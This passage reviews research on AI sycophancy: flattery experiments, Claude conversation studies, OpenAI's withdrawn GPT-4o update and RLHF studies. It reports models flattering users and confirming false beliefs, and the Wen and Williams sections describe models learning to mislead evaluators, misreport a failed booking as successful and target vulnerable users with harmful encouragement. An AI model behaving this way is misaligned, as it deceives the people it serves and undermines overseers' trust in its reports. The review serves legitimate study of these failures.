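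| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who got approval rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right, against 4.2 for those who got disapproval. Their willingness to repair the conflict, which combined apologising, making things better and changing something about themselves, was lower, at about 4.4 against 4.9. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

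The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had a settled view of them. The live assistant's replies also varied, while people given an imagined dispute read a fixed text.

Whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether they believed a person or an AI had written it made no clear difference either, although they rated the reply higher and trusted it more when they thought it came from a person. People can therefore trust a reply less because they think an AI wrote it and still be swayed by it.

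Approving replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may be why they made people less willing to apologise.

Ratings and later benefit seem to diverge here, but the experiments measured only what people said immediately after one exchange. Nobody checked whether they called the friend, whether the friend forgave them, or whether they later regretted what they had said. The closest measure of behaviour was the message they wrote to the other person, which contained an apology or an admission of fault in 75 percent of cases when the AI had disapproved and 50 percent when it had approved. The design suggests that these messages were written to imaginary people in imagined disputes.

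Apologising is also not always the better outcome. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the person was at fault. But in the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict and instructed the disapproving assistant to disapprove of whatever it heard. That assistant also served people badly if they had behaved well and came away doubting it.

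The experiments had no neutral assistant and no group that went without advice, so the table shows how much people's responses to approval and disapproval differed, but not which of the two caused the difference. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Later work by an overlapping team suggests that the missing comparison matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an approving assistant with a neutral one in 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, the approving assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The *Science* paper measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but some of the earlier effect may have come from the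 assistant that told people off.

### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

Cheng said in a Stanford article (2026) that she worried people would lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Researchers can't test this with a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues, who include Cheng and Lee, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an approving, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, for three weeks.

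Each person in the three AI groups had 12 conversations, four a week, with at least seven exchanges in each. They picked from 16 topics in which someone had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because approval could do harm. The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

People rated the approving assistant as more helpful than the other two throughout, felt better after talking to it and said more firmly that they would act on its advice. They also felt more understood by it from the beginning, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, as it did more slowly with the neutral assistant. Nothing else the researchers asked about after each conversation rose over time.

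The table compares the approving and neutral groups on what happened outside the chats, in standard deviations.

| | Approving compared with neutral | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for AI over friends and family as a source of advice | 0.19 higher | Unlikely |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 0.20 lower | Unlikely |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | Yes |
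| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | Yes |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | Possibly |

The assistants also did not differ in their effect on people's mood or general well-being. People who talked to the approving assistant were still inclined to take problems to friends and family first, but by a smaller margin.

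The paper's title comes from the fall in social satisfaction, which was small. The approving group averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale and the neutral group 5.70, so both were fairly content. The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, meaning they had made no main prediction about it.

The researchers think people were comparing other humans with the AI. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the AI. With the approving assistant, that gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. A friend who interrupts or has her own problems may seem a worse listener after a week with a chatbot that does neither. But the researchers controlled only which assistant people used, not how understood they felt, so this explanation is less certain than the difference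 in satisfaction itself.

It is also unclear whether anyone ended up worse off than they would have been without AI. The researchers asked about social satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, but the group without AI filled in surveys only at the start and end. The comparison is therefore between an approving assistant and a neutral one, and it supports the claim that approval is slightly worse for social satisfaction, at least for a few weeks.

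A separate experiment by the same team gives some idea of what people like about approval. Each of 500 people talked briefly to all three assistants, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The approving one was chosen by 54.6 percent, where an even split would be a third. Unlike the people who chose between mathematics plans, these people had tried all the options before choosing. Those who picked the approving assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

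*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some about personal matters and others about impersonal ones or anything they liked. The researchers asked them before and after whom they would talk to about personal issues, and the paper reports that their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen the support.

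### Advice that people followed

In the three-week experiment, the researchers had adjusted the chatbot's manner. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary use in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They gave 2,302 people, chosen to represent the British population, a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and contacted them again two to three weeks later. About 95 percent took part in the follow-up.

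Eight groups talked to the chatbot about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The eight groups differed in how the chatbot was set up, such as whether it was told to give concrete steps and whether it could see the person's answers to earlier questions.

When the researchers asked later, 75.6 percent of people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. In the control group, which got advice about hobbies, 59.5 percent said the same. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share among people who had discussed a problem from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Even among those who had called their problem very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice.

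These are self-reports, and someone who has agreed to a follow-up survey may feel awkward admitting that they did nothing. People also don't follow every suggestion a chatbot makes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, summarises an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, loneliness and similar matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, they scored 0.02 lower, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the advice had no detectable effect on well-being by then.

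At follow-up, the researchers asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had acted on it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. People also chose whether to follow the advice, so those who did may already have been doing better.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that talking to AI about a personal problem offers no measurable psychological advantage over chatting to it about a hobby. They didn't find harm either. In every group, about 6 to 8 percent of people got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, and the rate was no higher among those who had received personal advice. Because every group talked to AI, the experiment can't show whether the conversations were better than none.

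A general well-being score may also fail to show whether the advice served its purpose. Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview might get the job without feeling any calmer three weeks later. Another person might feel fine after following advice that damaged a friendship.

The trial provides little evidence about flattery in particular. An AI grader scored each conversation for sycophancy, and the overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers later analyzed parts of the score separately, flattery was associated with following the advice more, but they had not planned that analysis or varied flattery experimentally. They also filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them, although fewer than 1 percent of people would have seen one.

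### Which humans to compare with, and whether comfort counts

In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about Cheng and colleagues' paper. Meng accepts that flattery had the effects they measured and describes it as a predictable by-product of training on what users prefer, but questions the method. Meng's main objection, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that popular online comments and expert replies may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too.

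Meng has a point about the 49 percent. Strangers on Reddit have nothing to lose by telling a man that he behaved badly at his sister's wedding. His friends would probably be kinder, so a chatbot that seems sycophantic compared with the strangers might seem normal compared with his friends.

In their published reply, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single group of humans is a perfect comparison, because people use the same AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many people see AI as an impartial source. They report that the results held up when they used paid online judges in place of the forum. They say it is an open question whether friends and family would respond more or less like the AI than these judges did.

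The objection matters less for the experiments, because they measured how people's answers differed between two assistants, not between AI and humans. They rely on the forum only for the claim that people in the imagined disputes were in the wrong.

There is also some evidence that popular Reddit comments are not especially good advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants in which experts compared the top-voted replies on Reddit with advice from language models. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. However, the experts were judging how the advice read, and they neither had the problem themselves nor tried the advice.

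In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* (2026), Mikel Galar, a computer scientist at the Public University of Navarra, called the evidence solid but wanted it tested with more varied people and uses. All the participants were in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold where people have different expectations about blame and apology.

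Another objection is that comfort can be a benefit in itself. After a quarrel, people often want someone to take their side for an evening rather than list their faults. In extracts from a letter quoted by Simanaitis, Meng writes that reducing sycophancy could make an AI seem less empathetic. Findings by Rehani and colleagues support this worry. Readers who thought a chatbot was more sycophantic also tended to think it was more empathetic, and they liked a chatbot that seemed excited to engage, though they disliked one that seemed obsequious. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the *Science* paper, told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that sycophantic comments make people feel good.

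The three-week experiment gives this defence some support. People felt better after talking to the approving assistant, and their general well-being was no worse than with the other assistants. If they had wanted only comfort, their high ratings would have been accurate.

The defence is weaker if people believe they are getting an impartial opinion. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people often called the approving assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, people given the disapproving assistant described it that way about as often. In the experiment that varied the named source, approval also had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser more objective. Someone who knows that a friend is taking his side can allow for it when he decides whether to ring his sister, but these people apparently didn't know that the assistant was taking theirs.

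The people who tried all three assistants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment may have understood their choice better. Those who chose the approving assistant mostly praised its understanding, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. This may be because they could compare three answers to the same problem, whereas people in the *Science* experiments used only one assistant, as most chatbot users do when they ask about a quarrel.

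## Thumbs-up ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

In the flattery experiments, researchers decided which assistant would agree with people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied conversations that people had started with Claude for their own reasons, including many that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could have led them astray. They gave one much less often when they had acted on Claude's help and said they regretted it.

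### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone having relationship trouble who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees after hearing only one side, the person may come to believe something false about the partner. If Claude says that protecting oneself matters more than talking things through, the person may set aside a value they hold. If Claude drafts an angry message and the person sends it unchanged, they have done something they might not have done on their own.

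The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. Their definition of disempowerment excludes some people who end up worse off, such as someone who makes her own choice and is unlucky. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their own health. Every consultation has this potential, and whether it does harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

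The researchers rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and doing so across many areas of life is severe. They called disempowerment "actualised" when the conversation contained signs that it had happened.

### How often it happened

To find out how common these conversations are, the researchers randomly sampled 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as ordinary coding help, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,000 or so. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries written by the software.

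The table shows roughly how many conversations had each kind of potential.

| Could lead to | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that are not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions out of line with one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases were much more common in personal conversations. They occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, the most common subject.

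In conversations that could lead to false beliefs, Claude rarely made things up. It more often confirmed a suspicion the person already had, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED" in capitals. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and in one group of conversations Claude treated glances, emoji and the timing of texts as proof of romantic interest. In conversations involving value judgements, it called people's partners or relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic". When people were deciding what to do, it wrote whole messages for them to send, in some cases with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours".

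People usually asked for this help and seldom objected to what they got. Objecting may not have protected them. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9 percent where they didn't.

Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs of a regretted action in about one in 5,600. The researchers detected no actualised value distortion in this sample. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

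### What people rated highly and what they regretted

The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 interactions between October 2024 and November 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so the researchers could also use this set to look for changes over time. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs-up.

The table compares that baseline with the ratings of the conversations the researchers were interested in. It also lists the signs the software used to determine whether disempowerment had happened.

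| | Rating with moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Rating where those signs appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above the baseline | The person voiced firm belief in something false, or acted on it | Above the baseline |
| Value judgements | Above the baseline | The person adopted a judgement from Claude and later regretted or disowned it | Well below the baseline |
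| Actions | Above the baseline | The person acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it | Well below the baseline |

The action people regretted was often sending a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had written or helped write. Some messages made quarrels worse, and some recipients blocked the sender. One summary includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition", though this may not be the person's exact wording, because the researchers had the software give illustrative phrases rather than verbatim quotations.

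People who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed no regret. In one group of about 50 conversations, people came to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or the hidden feelings of someone they were attracted to. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most still held these beliefs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs can be distorted without their noticing, which would explain the high ratings, since a person who has accepted a falsehood has no reason to rate Claude poorly for it.

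Much of the contrast between the last two columns follows from the definitions. For values and actions, the software counted a case only if the person voiced regret or something close to it, and people who have just told Claude that its advice was a mistake are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. For beliefs, the person didn't have to voice regret. A remark such as "thanks for opening my eyes" was enough, and people who say that are likely to be pleased.

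This evidence doesn't fully support the statement in Anthropic's summary that people tend to rate such conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them. The study would not have counted someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was delighted with the result as a case of actualised distortion, so it doesn't show how people who act on Claude's advice generally rate it.

The high and low ratings also come from different conversations, and nobody rated the same help before and after acting on it, so the ratings don't show anyone changing their mind. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on the study, says that those affected "initially" rate these conversations positively, which wrongly suggests that the same people later rated them lower.

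The low ratings are partly like delayed ratings. The researchers analysed each conversation up to the reply that the person rated, so these people had already acted and regretted it when they gave the rating. But they may have been rating Claude's latest reply, perhaps its response to their complaint, rather than the original advice.

The result for value judgements is the least reliable of the three, because the researchers couldn't find any real examples of regretted values to test the software's instructions on while refining them. The software must have flagged some of the rated conversations, since the paper reports their ratings, but those flags may be false alarms.

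### How far the ratings can be trusted

The finding that people gave higher ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential doesn't depend on how regret is defined, but it has other weaknesses.

The ratings come only from people who chose to give them. Anthropic points out that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was notably good or bad, so ordinary conversations are probably underrepresented. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, even if the user was judging only part of it. For example, someone might discuss her marriage with Claude for an hour, ask it to correct the spelling in a letter, and give a thumbs-up because the corrections were good.

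Sharma and colleagues can't know how the same person would have rated a different reply. Perhaps people with personal problems are grateful to be heard and would have given a thumbs-up to more careful advice too. But the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so kinder ratings for conversations about relationships than for those about code can't be the whole explanation. The experiments on flattery, which compared replies to the same kind of problem, also found that people rated approving replies more highly.

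Timing may also explain part of the gap. Thumbs-ups rose from about 74 percent of ratings in the last three months of 2024 to about 83 percent from July to October 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common over this period, especially after May 2025, so they would tend to score above the average for the whole period even if people liked them no more than other conversations from the same month. If all of them had taken place after May 2025, timing alone would put them about 3 points above the baseline.

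It is unclear why these conversations became more common. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, which a release alone wouldn't explain. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may have sent less feedback about them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback.

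Claude Opus 4.5, which classified the conversations, also made errors. On 50 conversations that a person had also rated, it chose the same severity level 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. A one-level error matters most between mild and moderate, because that boundary determines whether a conversation counts. In the one-week sample, moderate cases outnumbered severe ones by about five to one for beliefs and about 50 to one for actions. If the rated conversations had a similar mix, the ratings mostly reflect cases near that boundary rather than severe ones.

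Because the researchers analysed each conversation separately, they couldn't follow anyone from one to the next. If a man asked Claude for a message on Monday and opened a new chat on Friday to say it had ended his engagement, the researchers would see two unrelated conversations.

Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the study used one Claude model to judge people's conversations with other Claude models. Outsiders can't check the conversations, but the researchers published the instructions they gave Claude so that other companies could run the same analysis. The results are unflattering to Anthropic, so the company's interests are less likely to have shaped them. *Who's in Charge?* also appeared at a leading conference in the field, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

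### Whether a preference model rewards such replies

Companies don't usually train an assistant on raw thumbs-ups alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers needed conversations in which a bad reply was a real possibility, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 that ended with the user making a doubtful claim or asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged whether each reply supported the distortion, for example by confirming a false belief or making the user's decision for them.

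The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which takes N replies to the same message and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. As N grows, the result depends more on the preference model.

Suppose 30 percent of the replies to a message make the user's decision for them. If the preference model's scores were unrelated to this, the highest-scoring reply would do so 30 percent of the time, however many replies there were. With four replies, a model that always scored such replies lower than the others would choose one only if all four were of that kind, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time. A model that always scored them higher would choose one 76 percent of the time. The researchers included both extremes for comparison.

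With the real preference model, the share of disempowering replies changed little as N increased. Choosing replies by its scores therefore did little to discourage them, but it didn't strongly encourage them either, although the thumbs-ups might have suggested it would.

The researchers include several pairs of replies in which the preference model gave the disempowering one the higher score. In one pair, a user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The higher-scoring reply, at 0.838, tells the user to stop, eat something immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other, at −0.139, also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. If these scores work like the preference scores described at the start, a person would pick the commanding reply about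 73 percent of the time.

The user doesn't seem to have lost anything by getting the commanding reply. They were too tired and hungry to think and had asked for a decision about lunch, so handing the question back may have been less helpful. If many of the 360 test cases are like this one, a preference model that doesn't penalise such replies may be working quite well.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the grading was noisy. Opus sometimes classified two replies differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes did so when the advice was identical, only because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best". They say the true effect may therefore be smaller than they measured. Since they chose the test conversations to provoke bad replies, the results don't show how often a preference model would favour such replies in ordinary use.

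### People who want someone else to decide

The researchers interpret the high ratings in two ways. People may approve of help that undermines their judgement, which would make short-term approval a poor guide for training an assistant. Alternatively, the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, values taken from someone else, or actions that don't fit the person's own values. They don't treat deference itself as a fault, since children defer to their parents, patients defer to doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which another person takes charge. Someone who hates writing difficult emails and is happy for Claude to write them may have lost nothing, and her thumbs-up would then be accurate.

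Some people do regret the messages they send with Claude's help. In the one-week sample, a little under 1 percent of conversations had moderate or severe potential for actions out of line with the person's values, and 0.018 percent contained a regretted action. That is roughly one regretted action for every 50 conversations in which someone handed over significant decisions. The other 49 would include people who were glad they had asked, people who had regrets but never told Claude, and people who hadn't yet sent the message. Researchers would have to ask them again later to tell these groups apart, and Sharma and colleagues recommend that future studies interview users and follow them across several conversations.

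## The GPT-4o update that ratings favoured and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update because the people who had tried it liked it. Four days after the release started, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people.

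OpenAI explained what happened in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short statement from the days after the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training and the tests. Both are OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake, and neither gives figures for how users rated the update.

### What changed in training

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI starts from a base model, trains it on examples of ideal replies, and then uses reinforcement learning, with several "reward signals" to score the model's replies. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the final model.

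The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

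A modest change in the weights can make a flattering reply score higher than a frank one, even if nobody decides that the assistant should flatter people. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply 1 point above the flattering one, and the signal from users' thumbs ratings scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal counts for 20 percent of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.4 points. If it counts for 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points.

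OpenAI did not claim that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and it published no comparison with a version trained without those ratings.

### What the tests found

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
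| A/B test | Thumbs, choices between replies and usage among a small number of users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Staff who spent time talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |

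OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but its pre-release checks did not yet include that work. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the update had praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

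OpenAI released the update because of the A/B test results, and withdrew it partly because of what people said after the release. The two kinds of feedback may have differed because people don't notice that praise is indiscriminate until they have read many replies or seen other people's online.

OpenAI measured what users liked and later made its own judgement of the model's behaviour, but it did not report whether anyone who used the update that weekend was worse off afterwards.

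### How ratings can rise while benefit falls

Suppose a developer compares an old assistant with a slightly more agreeable one in 100 conversations. Users prefer the new assistant's reply in all 100, so the average rating rises.

In 90 of the conversations, the new reply also helps more, for example by explaining something more patiently or encouraging someone to apply for a job she is qualified for. Each of these counts as a gain of 1 in later benefit. In the other ten, the new assistant agrees with something it should have questioned, such as a plan to stop taking a medicine, and each person ends up 12 worse off. The total change is 90 × 1 − 10 × 12 = −30, so benefit falls by an average of 0.3 per conversation.

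The ratings matched later benefit in 90 percent of conversations, which would normally count as a good record. They misled the developer because a thumbs-up counts the same whether the reply saved someone five minutes or damaged their health. The result also depends on how bad the rare cases are. If each harmful reply reduced benefit by 5 instead of 12, overall benefit would rise by 0.4 per conversation and the developer would be right to release the new assistant. The break-even point is a reduction of 9.

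A reviewer who read ten conversations at random would miss all the harmful ones about a third of the time. If the developer could identify the ten harmful conversations and keep the old replies in them, benefit would rise by 0.9 per conversation, and users would still like the new assistant better.

Choosing replies by an imperfect rating can still help people. Suppose a rating adds together how helpful a reply is and how charming it is, and the two are unrelated. Picking the better-rated of two replies would still raise benefit on average, because the more helpful reply would be more likely to have the higher rating. Benefit would rise by less than the ratings, though. Average benefit can fall only if pleasing people sometimes means helping them less, as when someone wants to hear that a bad plan is a good one.

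Training also repeats the choice many times. If another round made the assistant agreeable enough to do harm in 15 conversations instead of ten, ratings might rise again while the average change from the old assistant fell to −0.95.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Researchers had found signs of this problem well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 percent of the time.

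To find out whether people's choices encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data, in which people had marked their preferred reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but its effect was small. No feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

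The researchers then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and paired a convincing reply that agreed with the user with a truthful one. When the truthful reply only corrected the user, the preference model scored the agreeing reply higher 95 percent of the time. When the truthful reply also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. These figures overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts for each agreeing reply.

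Training Claude 2 with this preference model made it more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude, the chosen replies repeated the user's mistakes less often. So a preference model's effect depends partly on how developers use it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people judge the trained model's work. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. For the questions, the reward came from either a preference model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting website, or a model of how people had judged similar answers. Programs earned the reward if they passed two simple tests.

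People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly. The table shows how their judgements changed after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
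| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models gave hardly any more correct answers than before, so the higher approval came mostly from errors that people failed to notice. The models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed every one. The judges spent slightly longer on each program than before, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they hadn't become careless.

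These judges were experienced and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Someone who taps a thumbs-up usually has less time and no reward for accuracy. But the models were small, and the researchers could check the answers in both tasks. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answers were correct, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than the training method.

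Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closest to the situation OpenAI faced a few months later. They repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models simulating users. At the start, the model had ordinary safety training and behaved harmlessly in almost every case.

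After a few rounds, the model behaved differently in each of the four settings. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit theft. It reported a failed flight booking as successful because the simulated user couldn't see the error. It left out the risks when someone was considering something harmful, and it agreed with users' political views however extreme they were.

In the first setting, the researchers also tried having most of the simulated users give a thumbs-up to good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at typical conversations would have found very little wrong.

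If two conversations in 100 go wrong, average benefit falls only if each does more than 49 times as much harm as each of the others does good. That is a large ratio, but persuading a recovering addict to relapse might do that much harm.

The main weakness of this experiment is its simulated users. The researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies, and described them in ways that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people give less obvious clues. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic, and argue only that some real users probably give such feedback. They also found that standard tests for sycophancy often rated the manipulative models no worse than before. Adding safety training did little to change the harmful behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

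### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Later research has made the role of ratings less clear. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They gave each copy three tests of sycophancy, which measured whether it dropped a correct answer when challenged, sided with the user's opinions, or flattered people who asked for advice.

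Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the models' sycophancy scores after training on example replies were at least 92 percent as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should look at the example replies they choose as well as at users' preferences. This fits the 2023 finding that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. But ratings could still be partly to blame. In all three models' preference data, the preferred replies were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote many of the example replies, so the flattery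 in those replies may have come from that training.

None of the three models was trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from its users, so we can't learn from them what happens when a developer adds those ratings. OpenAI's account concerns a change between two versions of GPT-4o. An assistant can be fairly sycophantic before anyone rates it and become much more so when its developer gives ratings extra weight.

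### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

After OpenAI restored the earlier version, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until August 2025, when the company replaced it with GPT-5. Some users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) said these users wanted more time to move their work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

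By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the model's popularity, because free users had lost access to it the previous August, as Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* points out. Even 0.1 percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 500,000, although fewer people use it on any one day.

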